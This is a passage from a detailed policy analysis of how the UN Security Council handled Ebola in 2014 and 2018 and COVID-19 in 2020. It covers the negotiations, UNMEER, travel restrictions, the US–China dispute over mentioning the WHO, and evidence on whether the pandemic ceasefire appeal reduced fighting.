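The Council did not order governments to do any of this. It used the verbs "encourages", "calls on", "urges" and "requests". It used "decides" only in the last paragraph, to "remain seized of the matter", a formula that negotiators had taken out of the AIDS resolution. It did not invoke Chapter VII, although it used the phrase about a threat to peace that can allow it to use those powers. It also set no funding amount, number of beds or deadline, and did not require governments to explain the travel restrictions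 they kept.

The lack of a binding demand probably did little harm to the medical aid. It would have been hard to agree on how many nurses each state should send, and trying to do so could easily have divided the Council and slowed it down. The governments most able to help had also already begun to offer aid. Travel restrictions were harder to end without a binding demand, because governments had domestic political reasons to keep them.

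### A mission that the Council did not create

The Council did not set up the United Nations Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER), the UN's first emergency health mission, although accounts of the Council's action often include it. Resolution 2177 does not mention the mission. Ban proposed it in identical letters to the presidents of the Council and the General Assembly, and the Assembly welcomed the plan on 19 September in its resolution 69/1. The Assembly's backing mattered because the Assembly controls the UN budget. Members' compulsory dues paid for vehicles and helicopters while voluntary donations were still short.

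Ban wanted a new body because the existing ones had not agreed on who should lead. The WHO at first treated the outbreak as mainly a health crisis. Other agencies saw a much broader crisis but did not take charge because they lacked medical expertise. The committee of the main humanitarian organizations never gave Ebola its highest emergency rating. The Secretary-General could not direct the WHO, since it answers to its own member states.

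UNMEER borrowed its methods, and at first much of its equipment, from UN peacekeeping. Its first head, Anthony Banbury, came from the department that supplies peacekeeping missions. UNMEER put its headquarters in Accra, Ghana, which had no Ebola, and opened offices in the three worst-hit countries and later in Mali. Its job was to coordinate the UN agencies and provide transport and supplies, while others ran nearly all the treatment centres.

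By 14 October 2014, the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response had 84 international staff, a plane, five helicopters and 69 vehicles in the region. By the end of December it had 211 staff, 126 of them in the affected countries. Lupel and Snyder judge that it reached full capacity in six to eight weeks, which was fast for the UN but slow for an epidemic that had been doubling about every three weeks. UN staff lists contained few epidemiologists, and hiring rules made it hard to recruit them at short notice.

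### Where the money and the people came from

Donors gave far more after September 2014 than before it. Lupel and Snyder compare $155 million delivered by mid-September with $5.1 billion by January 2015. This comparison exaggerates the growth, because donors had paid only 49 per cent of the larger sum, or about $2.5 billion. That is still roughly sixteen times the September figure, though the two totals come from different trackers and may not cover the same donors.

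It is hard to tell how much of this was the Council's doing. Banbury told its members in November that their attention had been extremely important in mobilizing political will and resources, but he needed their support, so this is weak evidence. More specifically, officials from several UN agencies later told the UN's reviewers that they had found it easier to raise money after UNMEER was created, but the Assembly authorized that mission. Donors also had other reasons to give. The WHO's estimate of what it needed rose from $71 million in early August to $600 million in early September, and cases appeared in the United States and Spain that autumn.

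The largest national commitments cannot have resulted from the resolution, because governments announced them before the vote. President Barack Obama promised 3,000 troops for the region on 16 September, two days before the vote. Britain had already offered hundreds of staffed beds for Sierra Leone. Cuba was sending a medical brigade and said it was answering a call from the WHO and Ban. These governments may have timed their announcements with the Council meeting in mind, but they were also responding to the same grim forecasts as everyone else.

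The meeting itself probably had a stronger effect on smaller donors, because a scheduled appearance before the Council gave each government a reason to have something to announce. It lasted five hours and worked much like a pledging conference. Germany's foreign minister set aside another €5 million that day, Norway had tripled its contribution, and Malaysia was shipping 20.9 million rubber gloves.

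The countries that sent help also chose where it went. Following long-standing historical ties, American forces worked mainly in Liberia, British forces in Sierra Leone and French forces in Guinea. Banbury told the Council in November that Guinea had not received the attention and resources that Liberia and Sierra Leone had. The Council had named all three countries in its resolution but had no means of dividing the aid among them.

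### Governments kept their travel restrictions

The call to end the isolation of the three countries was the clearest test of the resolution, since governments had to stop doing something to comply. The results were poor. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel found that nearly a quarter of WHO member states had imposed travel bans or other measures that the agency had not called for. The International Health Regulations already bound those states, so the Council was asking them to obey a treaty they were breaking.

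Ghana and two airlines helped keep the region reachable by air, but they had decided to do so before the Council voted. Ghana let the UN resume flights between Monrovia and Accra, which gave health workers a way in, and the Council thanked it in the resolution. Royal Air Maroc and Turkish Airlines kept flying to the region.

In late October Australia, which had voted for resolution 2177, suspended visas for people from the affected countries, and Canada soon took a similar step. On 21 November Australia's foreign minister chaired another Council meeting. In a presidential statement, reproduced in the UN Security Council's *Peace and security in Africa* (2014), members expressed "continued concern" about trade and travel restrictions. They strongly urged governments, airlines and shipping companies to keep links open, as they had two months earlier.

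A few governments may have relaxed their restrictions because of the Council, and others may have decided against new ones. But the panel called it untenable that governments did not take their obligations under the Regulations seriously. It asked the committee due to review the Regulations to consider disincentives for travel and trade measures that go beyond the WHO's advice. The governments closing their borders were responding to frightened voters, and the Council had given them no reason to fear consequences for ignoring it.

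### When the epidemic turned

The response had two main targets: to have 70 per cent of people with Ebola in care and to make 70 per cent of burials safe, both within 60 days of 1 October. The WHO had advised that meeting these targets would turn the epidemic around. On 14 October Banbury warned the Council that the UN had no plan in case the response missed them. Bruce Aylward of the WHO expected about 10,000 new cases a week by 1 December.

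Responders met most of the targets. The United Nations' *Letter dated 12 January 2015 from the Secretary-General* (2015) reports that Guinea, Liberia and much of Sierra Leone reached 70 per cent isolation by 1 December. Four districts in Sierra Leone did not, including the capital, Freetown, and other places where the virus was spreading fast. By the end of December, teams were collecting about 95 per cent of reported bodies within 24 hours in Liberia and Sierra Leone, and 88 per cent in Guinea. The number of burial teams had risen from about 50 in mid-October to 254.

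These percentages counted only the cases and deaths known to officials, and Banbury told the Council in November that the true figures were therefore much lower. Guinea, for example, reached the isolation target by the start of December and then recorded its worst week of the epidemic so far. The three countries could not meet the next goal, to isolate every patient and make every burial safe by 1 January, even though by then they had enough beds and burial teams in total. Many of the beds were in the wrong districts, and some families still hid their sick or washed their dead in secret.

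The timing of the peaks is the best available check on what the September decisions achieved.

| Country | Highest weekly count in 2014 | New cases in that week | New cases in the last week of December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | Mid-September | More than 450 | 31 |
| Sierra Leone | Last week of November | 537 | 337 |
| Guinea | Week ending 24 December | 156 | 144 |

Liberia's weekly count of new Ebola cases peaked around the day of the Council's vote and fell to about 80 by mid-November. UNMEER had barely arrived when the decline began, and much of the new foreign help was still on its way. By late December, patients filled only 12 per cent of Liberia's Ebola treatment beds. The beds were a sensible precaution given the forecasts, but most of them came too late to explain the decline.

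UN officials gave the main credit to the people of the region. Nabarro told the Council that communities had made the hard decision to abandon generations of traditional practices, especially in caring for the sick and burying the dead. Banbury said the UN took no credit for those changes. Aid still helped, because radio campaigns and house visits spread the advice, and burial teams and ambulances let people follow it.

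The case that outside help made a difference is stronger in Sierra Leone, where cases kept rising for ten weeks after the vote. On 17 December the government, with UNMEER's support, began an intensive operation in and around Freetown. It nearly doubled the country's treatment beds within the month, and UNMEER helped move a European laboratory there from Liberia. By then cases had already fallen from their late-November peak, but the new beds were in the area that most needed them.

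Mali is the clearest example of UNMEER acting quickly. After a second person brought the virus into the country in November, the mission opened an office in the capital at the president's request and sent equipment from Liberia. The outbreak ended after eight cases. Mali's government had also been preparing since May, so the UN was helping a state that was ready to act.

Far fewer Ebola cases were reported than forecast, but nobody can say how much of the difference was due to the Council. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone alone could have 550,000 cases by mid-January, or 1.4 million after allowing for unreported ones. All the affected countries together had reported 20,206 by the end of December. In the last week of November, when Aylward had expected about 10,000 new cases a week, the three countries reported 657 confirmed ones.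 By March 2016 the WHO had counted 28,638 cases and 11,316 deaths. The forecasts extrapolated from a period of rapid growth, but people change how they behave when their neighbours are dying. The difference therefore reflects local caution and foreign aid as well as forecasts that were too high.

### What the reviewers concluded

The UN's reviewers interviewed 175 people and held three round tables. They found that UNMEER was good at attracting resources, setting a common plan and supplying transport, but much weaker at coordinating work in the field. Its headquarters was too large and too far from the patients. The mission often bypassed the UN humanitarian office, which already had coordinators and procedures that aid groups knew. Charities complained that it hardly consulted them.

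Lupel and Snyder reached similar conclusions. They considered the mission necessary because the response was going so badly by September, and they thought one of its most important contributions was the political attention it drew. They also acknowledged that many countries increased their help around the time it launched, so its own effect was hard to isolate. Their institute had worked with Ban's office on the UN's official review, so the two studies share much of their evidence and are not independent.

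The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel was more sceptical. It agreed that the world needed highly visible action by September 2014 and that UNMEER had brought in political and financial support. But it thought the mission might have been unnecessary if the UN's humanitarian agencies had joined in earlier. For future crises, it advised against creating another such mission and preferred a special envoy who could press governments for money and attention. On this view, the Council and the Assembly were making up for failures from months earlier.

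The panel placed much of the blame on the WHO and the states that fund it. Compulsory contributions made up less than a quarter of the WHO's budget, and the agency had no core fund for emergencies. In May 2015, during the epidemic, its member states again declined to raise those contributions, although many of them had co-sponsored a resolution eight months earlier that called Ebola a threat to world peace.

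The panel recommended that the UN work out procedures for bringing particular health matters before the Council. Global Observatory points out that the head of the WHO has no formal way to recommend that the Council take up a subject, however serious the outbreak. In 2014 Ebola reached the Council because an American ambassador chose to raise it.

### Ebola in a war zone

Four years later the Council faced Ebola in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where dozens of armed groups were active and the UN already had a large peacekeeping mission. The Congolese government declared the outbreak on 1 August 2018. By the end of October it had reported 239 confirmed and 35 probable cases and at least 120 deaths, and attackers were striking response teams three or four times a week, according to News24's *UN demands immediate halt to attacks in Ebola areas in DRC* (2018). Each attack could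 stop work for days. Vaccinators then missed contacts of patients, some of whom fell ill and infected others.

All fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted for *Resolution 2439 (2018)* on 30 October 2018. Two elected members, Ethiopia and Sweden, had led the negotiations (meeting record, UN Security Council, 2018). The United States had led in 2014, but elected members could lead in 2018 because the conflict was already on the Council's agenda and nobody defended the armed groups.

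The Council also acted before the WHO declared an international emergency. A WHO expert committee had advised against a declaration two weeks before the vote, and the agency did not make one until 17 July 2019, more than eight months after the vote. The committee was judging the risk of international spread, while the Council was dealing with violence in a war it had followed for years. Members also said they feared the virus would reach Uganda, Rwanda, South Sudan and Burundi.

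The Council used firmer language in 2018 than in 2014. It condemned the attacks and called for all armed groups to cease hostilities immediately, naming the Allied Democratic Forces, an Islamist group of Ugandan origin. CIDRAP's *UN calls down international law in DRC Ebola outbreak* (2018) reports that the Council demanded respect for international law and safe, unhindered access for medical staff and their supplies. The Council also encouraged the government and the WHO to keep improving the accuracy of their daily figures.

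This led to no clear change on the ground. In 2014 the Council addressed governments that wanted to help, or at least to appear helpful. In 2018 it made demands of militias that had ignored it for years, and it sent no additional troops to enforce those demands. In February 2019 attackers set fire to parts of two treatment centres run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Katwa and Butembo. In April gunmen killed Richard Mouzoko, a Cameroonian doctor working for the WHO, at a hospital in Butembo. The outbreak lasted until June 2020 and became the second largest on record, with 3,470 cases and 2,287 deaths, even though health workers now had an effective vaccine.

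Some of the violence also arose because many people in the region distrusted the government and suspected the Ebola teams of serving it. A ceasefire could not have solved that problem. Suspicion grew in December 2018, when the electoral commission cited Ebola and insecurity in postponing the presidential vote in Beni and Butembo, two opposition strongholds, until after the new president was due to take office. Protesters attacked an Ebola centre in Beni the next day. UN peacekeepers could escort vaccination teams to villages, but they could not convince residents that the teams had come to help, and the presence of soldiers sometimes made residents harder to convince.

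## Why did the Council take until July 2020 to act on COVID-19?

The Congolese Ebola outbreak was still under way when COVID-19 spread to every inhabited continent, including the permanent members' countries. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, Chan's successor at the WHO, declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020 and called it a pandemic on 11 March. On 23 March António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, appealed for a global ceasefire so that aid could reach people in war zones. Diplomats said all fifteen Council members agreed with him, but the Council took 100 days to pass a resolution backing his appeal. By then COVID-19 had killed more than 500,000 people (Rushton, *Can we rely on the Security Council during health emergencies?*, 2022).

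Most accounts blame the United States and China for the delay. Civil society leaders who condemned the Council on 19 May named those two governments as the main cause of its failure, according to the International Rescue Committee (2020), an aid organization. This explanation is largely right for mid-April to June, but it explains less about the weeks before, when members also disagreed about sanctions, counter-terrorism and whether the Council should deal with a disease at all.

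### Two drafts and no meeting

Estonia, then an elected member, made the first attempt on 18 March by proposing a press statement, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Resolution on COVID-19*. China and South Africa asked what the pandemic had to do with international peace and security, and whether the Council should comment on the global economy. Press statements require unanimity, so their doubts were enough to stop it.

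Inter Press Service's *US Pulls the Plug on a UN Global Cease-Fire Resolution* (2020) instead describes Estonia's text as a draft resolution from early March, and cites a diplomat who said China was the main opponent because the text mentioned human rights. Security Council Report had already given the 18 March date in early April, soon after the events, so its version is probably more reliable. In both versions, China objected and the Council did not adopt the text.

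China also held the Council presidency in March. That month its ambassador, Zhang Jun, called the pandemic a public health matter outside the Council's "geopolitical" concerns, as Patrick reported in *As COVID-19 Runs Rampant, the UN Security Council Must Act* (2020).

At about the same time, President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed a summit of the five permanent members and opened talks among them on a resolution calling for a global ceasefire. The talks soon stalled because the United States and China could not agree on the name and origin of the virus or on how to describe the early response to it. The elected members had no part in the talks, and Estonia paused work on its statement when it saw how far apart the two governments were.

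At the end of March, Tunisia circulated a separate draft among the ten elected members. Tunisia initially planned a broad resolution, with passages on training medics and developing a vaccine. Most diplomats thought this went too far, and one European official warned the Council not to "bite off more than it can chew", according to International Crisis Group's *Salvaging the Security Council's Coronavirus Response* (2020). Both groups of members then concentrated on the ceasefire, which was plainly the Council's business.

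The elected members also disagreed among themselves about sanctions. On 26 March, Guterres had suggested to the leaders of the G20 economies that governments waive sanctions that could weaken a country's response to the virus. South Africa wanted the Council to take this up, and several other elected members supported it. The European members replied that the United States would never agree. They were also worried about the European Union's own sanctions, which they said already had humanitarian exemptions.

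On 8 April Tunisia put its draft under a "silence procedure", in which members accept a text unless one of them objects before a deadline. South Africa objected the next day. Belgium and Germany then agreed to add language on sanctions, although they expected the permanent members to remove it. Estonia still had reservations, so the relevant paragraphs stayed in brackets.

### The first meeting, on 9 April

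The Council had still not met on the pandemic by 2 April, when the nine elected members other than South Africa wrote to the presidency asking for a closed video meeting with Guterres. The letter came two days after China's presidency ended, and its nine signatures made it hard to refuse. The elected members could have sent it in March, and Security Council Report had suggested a briefing on 21 March.

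Guterres told Council members on 9 April that the pandemic was a significant threat to international peace and security and could lead to more unrest and violence. They agreed only on "press elements", a few lines for the media that are the weakest response the Council can give in public. They expressed support for Guterres's efforts and recalled the need for unity, but they did not endorse the ceasefire.

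### What to call the virus

The Trump administration wanted any Council text to say that the virus came from Wuhan, China, and to give the date the outbreak began. China wanted praise for its efforts to contain the virus, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Administration Tries and Fails to Get the United Nations to Blame*, which summarizes an NBC News report. Patrick adds that the United States also wanted the text to mention the Chinese origin of SARS, a related disease that spread in 2003. In an email to other countries' missions, China accused the Americans of making groundless accusations to avoid responsibility for their failures.

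A State Department official told Fox News (*Coronavirus crisis sparks new tensions between US and China*) that Council members had to recognize the threat that China's "mishandling of the outbreak" posed to international peace and security. Part of this argument had a precedent, since the Council had encouraged more transparent reporting in its 2018 Ebola resolution. But that resolution was addressed to a government that wanted the Council's help, and it didn't ask that government to accept blame. China could veto any resolution that asked it to accept blame for COVID-19.

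The United States had already failed to get similar language into a joint statement of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies that does not include China, according to BloombergQuint's *U.S. Bid to Single Out China at UN Stalls Amid Wider Effort*. By about 9 April, France had persuaded the United States and China to call the disease COVID-19. It had also resolved another problem by promising an exemption for counter-terrorism operations, and agreement on the resolution now seemed close.

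### Whether to mention the WHO

On 14 April President Donald Trump announced that the United States would stop funding the WHO while it reviewed the agency's handling of the pandemic. He accused the agency of failing to stop the virus when it first appeared and of repeating what the Chinese government told it. About six weeks later he said the United States would end its relationship with the WHO.

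From then on, American diplomats refused any reference to the WHO, and China insisted on one. The Council had mentioned the agency in its earlier resolutions on HIV/AIDS and Ebola without difficulty. According to International Crisis Group, China held out because it wanted to avoid criticism of its own conduct and saw a chance to embarrass the United States for abandoning the agency.

France and Tunisia had by now merged their drafts. They circulated the merged draft on 21 April and noted that members would settle the wording on the WHO last. Six days later, they lengthened the proposed humanitarian pause in fighting from 30 to 90 days because some members thought 30 too short for delivering aid. The United States offered to withdraw all its other requests, including one for language on "transparency", if the text left out the WHO. Some members tried to persuade China to give way for the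 sake of the ceasefire.

At a meeting on 5 May, Russia, Indonesia, Niger, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, South Africa and Vietnam also supported mentioning the WHO, because they were concerned that leaving it out during a pandemic would send a bad signal. If these six and China had withheld their votes, a text without the WHO would have had eight votes, one too few to pass, even without a Chinese veto.

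On 7 May France and Tunisia proposed a compromise. Their new draft stressed the need to support "all relevant entities of the United Nations system, including specialized health agencies". This was a clear reference to the World Health Organization, the UN's only specialized health agency, without naming it. The draft did not mention transparency either, but it welcomed "all efforts and measures" that Guterres had proposed for countries in conflict. Guterres had called for transparency, as NBC New York's *US Objects to UN Resolution on Coronavirus in Dispute With China* points out, so the Americans could read that phrase as covering their concern. He had also called for sanctions relief, so the phrase offered something to South Africa and Russia too.

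Members had until 2 p.m. on 8 May to object, and the United States objected at around noon. Several diplomats said that senior American officials had appeared to accept the text the night before. According to International Crisis Group, American and Chinese diplomats in New York were ready to compromise, but officials in Washington overruled the American diplomats. These accounts come mostly from diplomats speaking anonymously, but they agree with one another. The State Department instead accused China of repeatedly blocking compromises and of using the resolution to spread a false account of the outbreak.

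According to International Crisis Group's *What's Happened to the UN Secretary-General's COVID-19 Ceasefire Call?* (2020), the other fourteen members had all accepted the text. This is slightly oversimplified, because Russia had also asked for more time that Friday.

### Looking for a way around

The State Department proposed that the Council adopt either a resolution limited to the ceasefire or a longer one that dealt fully with transparency and accountability. Estonia and Germany took up the idea of a short text, and Estonia circulated a draft informally, but it attracted little support.

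Some members wanted to put the May text to a vote to see whether the United States or China would veto it, but France and Tunisia declined. They may have been right that a veto was likely, and a public split would have weakened an appeal for armed groups to stop fighting. But a vote would have forced the United States and China either to let the text through by abstaining or to defend a veto in the middle of a pandemic, and nobody can know which they would have chosen.

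Pavone argues in *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19* that the United States could not have blocked the resolution, because the veto covers the Council's decisions and not its recommendations. The argument is weak because the Charter's voting rule refers expressly to "decisions under Chapter VI", most of which are recommendations.

Negotiations made little progress for several weeks. In June France and Tunisia proposed more indirect wording, in which the Council would say that it had "considered" General Assembly resolution 74/270, adopted on 2 April. In that resolution the Assembly had acknowledged the WHO's crucial role and called on states to apply the agency's recommended guidelines. The Council could therefore refer to a text about the WHO without naming the agency. The other members supported the idea, the United States approved it, and China then accepted it.

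Sanctions caused one more difficulty. France and Tunisia finalized the resolution on 28 June without another silence procedure. At the request of the United States, they had changed the text from "welcoming" Guterres's proposals to "recognizing" them. Russia objected, since those proposals included sanctions relief, and said it would submit amendments by the morning of 30 June, but it sent none.

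The members voted by letter over the next 24 hours. On 1 July Heusgen (2020), the German ambassador and the Council's new president, announced that all fifteen had voted for resolution 2532. The Council demanded a halt to fighting in the conflicts on its agenda and called for the 90-day pause.

The United States and China had settled little, as shown by their written explanations of their votes, which Negri quotes in *Introductory Note to United Nations Security Council Resolution 2532*. The United States regretted the lack of "crucial language" on transparency and data-sharing. China welcomed the reference to the Assembly's resolution, which it said reflected full recognition of the central role of the UN and the WHO. They were still arguing about the virus's origin in September, when the American ambassador, Kelly Craft, accused China at a Council meeting of "unleashing this plague onto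 the world", as Gowan recounts in *The UN at Crossroads of COVID-19*.

### How much of the delay was about Washington and Beijing?

The negotiators got past most of the obstacles well before July.

| Obstacle | Who disagreed | When members got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a pandemic was the Council's business | China and South Africa had doubts | Early April, once both drafts centred on a ceasefire |
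| Naming the virus's origin | The United States and China | Around 9 April |
| Counter-terrorism operations | Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted an exemption | Around 9 April |
| Sanctions relief | South Africa and Russia wanted it; the United States and European members resisted | 30 June, when Russia let the final wording stand |
| Mentioning the WHO | The United States refused; China and six others wanted it | Late June |

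The dispute over the WHO clearly caused the most delay. By early May the United States had offered to drop its other requests, and the exemption for counter-terrorism was in the text. Without the WHO dispute, the Council could plausibly have adopted a resolution then, about eight weeks earlier than it did. Those eight weeks make up a little over half of the 100 days.

The count of 100 days also leaves out the weeks before Guterres's appeal. Estonia proposed its press statement 48 days after the WHO declared an international emergency. In 2014 the Council adopted its Ebola resolution only 41 days after the equivalent declaration. The argument about "Wuhan" cannot explain those first seven weeks, because there was no text to argue over. The likelier reason is that nearly all the known cases in February were in China. The West African governments had asked for help in 2014, but China did not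 want the Council to discuss an epidemic on its territory and could have vetoed any resolution about it.

Doubts about the Council's mandate mattered most in March. South Africa's doubts were probably sincere, since it had joined Russia and India in questioning whether pandemics belonged in the Council during a 2011 debate (Goodwin 2022, *The UN Security Council and Non-Traditional Security Threats*). China's doubts are harder to separate from its interests, because it had voted for the 2014 resolution that called Ebola a threat to peace. These doubts helped to block Estonia's statement and to shift the negotiations towards a ceasefire, but they no longer delayed the text after early April.

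Russia and the United States had a more practical concern, about counter-terrorism. Both were fighting in Syria and elsewhere, and neither would accept a resolution that obliged it to stop. The Council eventually exempted operations against Islamic State, Al-Qaeda and other groups it had listed as terrorist. France took a couple of weeks to arrange this, but the dispute over the virus's name was blocking the text anyway.

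Remote work explains even less of the delay. New York was at the centre of the outbreak in March, and the members spent much of the second half of the month working out how to meet by video. But on 27 March China, as president, set out a procedure for voting by letter, and within days the Council used it to adopt resolutions on other subjects, including Somalia and Darfur. The Council could therefore have voted on COVID-19 more than three months before it did. Diplomats may have found it harder to strike deals by video than in person, but the deal in May failed because of a decision in Washington.

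The lack of a leading state did more damage, though it is hard to tell how many days of delay it caused. In 2014 the Council backed an American-led aid effort that was already under way. In 2020, International Crisis Group argues, the United States stayed on the sidelines and China did not take its place, so the Council had no such effort to support. The UN also had few staff in the countries where the virus struck early, such as Iran and Italy. France and Tunisia led the drafting with some skill, but they could not offer the United States or China anything that mattered more to those two countries than their quarrel with each other.

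### What the General Assembly managed on 2 April

The General Assembly dealt with the same pandemic and the same two governments, and it adopted resolution 74/270 ten days after Guterres's appeal, with 188 co-sponsors. Its rules were in one respect stricter than the Council's. Because the Assembly could not meet in person, a draft passed only if no member objected during a waiting period. The National's *Saudi Arabia and Russia pandemic resolutions blocked at UN* points out that this gave all 193 states a veto.

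The Assembly acted sooner than the Council, but it had an easier job. It asked states in its resolution to cooperate, share information and follow the WHO's guidelines. States were free to ignore these requests, and the Assembly did not try to stop any wars. Its new procedure also proved unreliable, and by late April objections had defeated drafts from Saudi Arabia and Russia.

Timing also helped the Assembly. It acted twelve days before Trump announced the funding halt, and the United States let through a text that praised the WHO. If the Council had finished its own resolution by then, a sentence on the agency might have drawn no objection. Security Council Report dates the American objections from 14 April. The Associated Press article published by NBC New York puts the start of the WHO dispute in late March, which would have left the Council less time, but the later date fits better with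 the American decision not to block the Assembly's text.

If that is right, the smaller disputes of March and early April did more harm than delay the Council by a few weeks, because they took up the time before the WHO became a problem. Richard Gowan, who followed the UN for International Crisis Group, thought a resolution would also have done the most good then, because armed groups in several countries were responding to Guterres's appeal.

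### Was the delay typical of the Council?

Farrall and Michaelsen (2021) call the Council's weak response "more predictable than surprising" in *The UN Security Council's response to Covid-19: From the Centre to the Periphery?* They find three habits in how the Council handles crises. It hesitates over non-traditional threats and is badly equipped for them, even when it has precedents to follow. It struggles to act when permanent members disagree. But it can still handle procedure reliably well when everything else fails. The rapid move to video meetings and written votes is a good example.

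Rushton similarly argues that the Council tends to act on health only once a problem has become a global crisis. He grants that Trump's hostility to international bodies made agreement harder in 2020, but notes that the Council has been divided for most of its existence.

Pavone argues that the Council took the lead on Ebola in 2014 but "manifestly failed" to do so on COVID-19, while the General Assembly and other UN bodies were already at work. Gowan told a conference audience that the Council had "disgraced itself".

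The record on disease alone supports Pavone. The Council adopted its first COVID-19 resolution 153 days after the WHO's declaration, almost four times as long as it had taken over Ebola in 2014. According to International Crisis Group, pandemics had often seemed before 2020 to be among the most promising non-traditional threats for the Council to work on. On their own, the earlier health resolutions gave little reason to expect a stalemate over a routine mention of the WHO.

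But in those earlier cases no permanent member had been accused of causing the outbreak. The Council's record on wars is a better guide to what happens when one is, and on that record Farrall and Michaelsen have the stronger case, because the Council had been failing for years to agree on Syria and Ukraine. The Council predictably stalled once the United States began to blame China, but it was much less predictable that it would stay stalled for weeks after the two had stopped arguing about the virus's name in the text, even though every member said it supported the proposed ceasefire. One diplomat called the whole process "trivial". International Crisis Group explains that the ceasefire was nobody's overwhelming priority, and that the other members did not care enough about it to challenge either power.

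## What did the COVID-19 resolutions achieve?

Many of the truces that followed Guterres's ceasefire appeal had already ended when the Council adopted resolution 2532 on 1 July 2020. He had wanted them to let aid through and create opportunities for diplomacy. *Pandemic Pauses* (Wise, Badanjak and colleagues, 2021) counts at least 171 states that had declared support for the appeal by June. Most of them were not fighting a war, so they gave up little by supporting a ceasefire.

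Those who were fighting responded much less, according to *Call Unanswered* (2020), ACLED's review from seven weeks after the appeal. ACLED, the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project, records battles, bombings and attacks on civilians. Its researchers looked at 43 countries with at least 50 violent events since January. In ten of them, a government or armed group had welcomed the appeal, declared a truce or agreed one with an opponent. Welcoming a truce did not necessarily reduce the fighting. Both sides in Libya's civil war welcomed one just before the appeal, and the fighting between them then increased.

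ACLED also followed the more serious offers until late April or early May.

| Country | Who offered to stop | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia | The National Liberation Army (ELN), a guerrilla group, for the month of April | One clash in April, with a rival armed group; the ELN then refused a permanent ceasefire |
| Philippines | The government on 18 March and communist rebels on 26 March | Fighting fell briefly, then reached its highest level of the year in the week of 19 April |
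| Thailand | The main separatist group in the south, on 3 April | No separatist violence until a police raid on 30 April |
| Yemen | The Saudi-led coalition, from 9 April | The Houthi rebels refused to join, and coalition air strikes continued |
| Cameroon | One separatist group, for 14 days from 22 March | The largest separatist group refused to join, and violence continued |

Colombia and Thailand had the clearest lulls in fighting, but Thailand's began on 20 March, three days before the appeal, and the separatists did not mention the UN when they announced their pause. The Philippine government and the Cameroonian group had also declared their truces before Guterres spoke. On 27 May he said support for his appeal had not turned into concrete action, according to Rappler, a Philippine news site.

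### The terms of resolution 2532

In the resolution's first numbered paragraph, the Council demanded a general and immediate end to hostilities "in all situations on its agenda". That covered the wars in Syria, Yemen and Libya, but not insurgencies the Council had never taken up, such as those in the Philippines and southern Thailand. In the second paragraph, it used the weaker verb "calls upon" to ask all parties to armed conflicts anywhere to pause fighting for at least 90 consecutive days so that aid could get through and medical teams could evacuate patients.

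The third paragraph exempted operations against groups the Council had listed as terrorist. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) called this a clear carve-out for operations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. Listed and unlisted groups often fought in the same places, especially in north-western Syria, so a government could keep attacking both and say it was complying.

Lawyers disagree about whether the ceasefire demand was binding. In any case, the Council did not threaten sanctions against anyone who ignored it or set up a way to record violations. USIP hoped the Secretary-General's updates to the Council would expose the worst offenders. But the Council had asked him to report on the UN's pandemic work in countries at war and on whether its missions could still do their jobs, not to list who was still fighting.

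Most of the remaining paragraphs were instructions to the UN itself. The Council asked Guterres to have peacekeepers help host governments contain the virus and keep aid moving, and to protect the health of the UN's own staff. Senior officials described the results at a January 2021 meeting, summarized in the United Nations' *Risk of Instability, Tension Growing, amid Glaring Inequalities in Global COVID-19 Recovery*. Missions in Mali, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Sudan had used their radio stations to broadcast accurate information about the virus. The UN had carried out 140 medical evacuations, and had recorded 2,486 cases and 24 deaths among mission personnel and their dependants. As with HIV, the easiest work to document took place inside the UN's own operations. But missions had begun helping host governments before July, so the Council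 was partly endorsing what they already did.

### Counting truces and battles

Wise and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh tracked ceasefires during the pandemic with partners including the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and ETH Zurich. They counted any declaration by a warring party that it would stop fighting from a specific time, even if it reserved the right to shoot back. Between March 2020 and March 2021 they found 25 ceasefires in 17 countries. Only six were agreements between opponents, and twelve mentioned COVID-19. Those with a time limit usually lasted 14 to 30 days, far short of the 90 days the Council wanted.

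Wise and colleagues think the resolution gave the appeal some new momentum at first, but truces became rarer as the summer went on. Some of the later ones grew out of older negotiations. A July 2020 ceasefire in eastern Ukraine, for example, followed years of mediation by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, and its text did not mention the virus. In January 2021, Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's head of political affairs, nevertheless said that Guterres's appeal had helped faltering peace processes there and in Libya, Afghanistan and Mozambique. At the same meeting, India's representative said that many of the ceasefires had never been negotiated and had since expired or broken down.

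War broke out between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh on 27 September 2020, within 90 days of the resolution (Chekijian and Bazarchyan, *Violation of the Global Ceasefire in Nagorno-Karabagh*, 2021). The Edinburgh researchers closed their ceasefire tracker in March 2022 with 101 entries, which included extensions and related events as well as new truces. Their *Final Update to the Ceasefires in a Time of Covid-19 Tracker* (PeaceRep, 2022) concluded that negotiators had quickly returned to "business as usual".

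It is hard to say whether 25 ceasefires in a year is many or few. Wise and colleagues noted that they had no comparable count for earlier years. *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) now provides a rough one, listing 2,202 ceasefires in civil conflicts from 1989 to 2020, or about 69 a year. Next to that average, 25 does not look like a surge. But the two projects may count extensions and repeated truces differently, so the gap is not proof that ceasefires became rarer.

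Deaths in conflict fell by more than a fifth from 2019 to 2020, according to ACLED figures cited in *The COVID-19 pandemic and war*. The appeal and the resolution do not account for all of this decline. Violence involving the Taliban had begun to fall before their agreement with the United States in late February, and a truce in north-western Syria dated from 5 March. Journalists were also less able to travel, so some fighting may have gone unreported.

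Mehrl and Thurner (2020), in *The Effect of the Covid-19 Pandemic on Global Armed Conflict*, tried to separate the effect of the pandemic from such trends. They used ACLED's weekly battle counts from January 2018 to April 2020, excluding the Americas. Because the virus reached countries at different times, they could compare the change in battles after a country's first case with the change over the same weeks in countries that had not yet reported one. On average, they found almost no effect, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about three fewer to about two more battles per country each week. Stay-at-home orders had no clear global effect either, but in the Middle East they were associated with an estimated 20 more battles per country each week.

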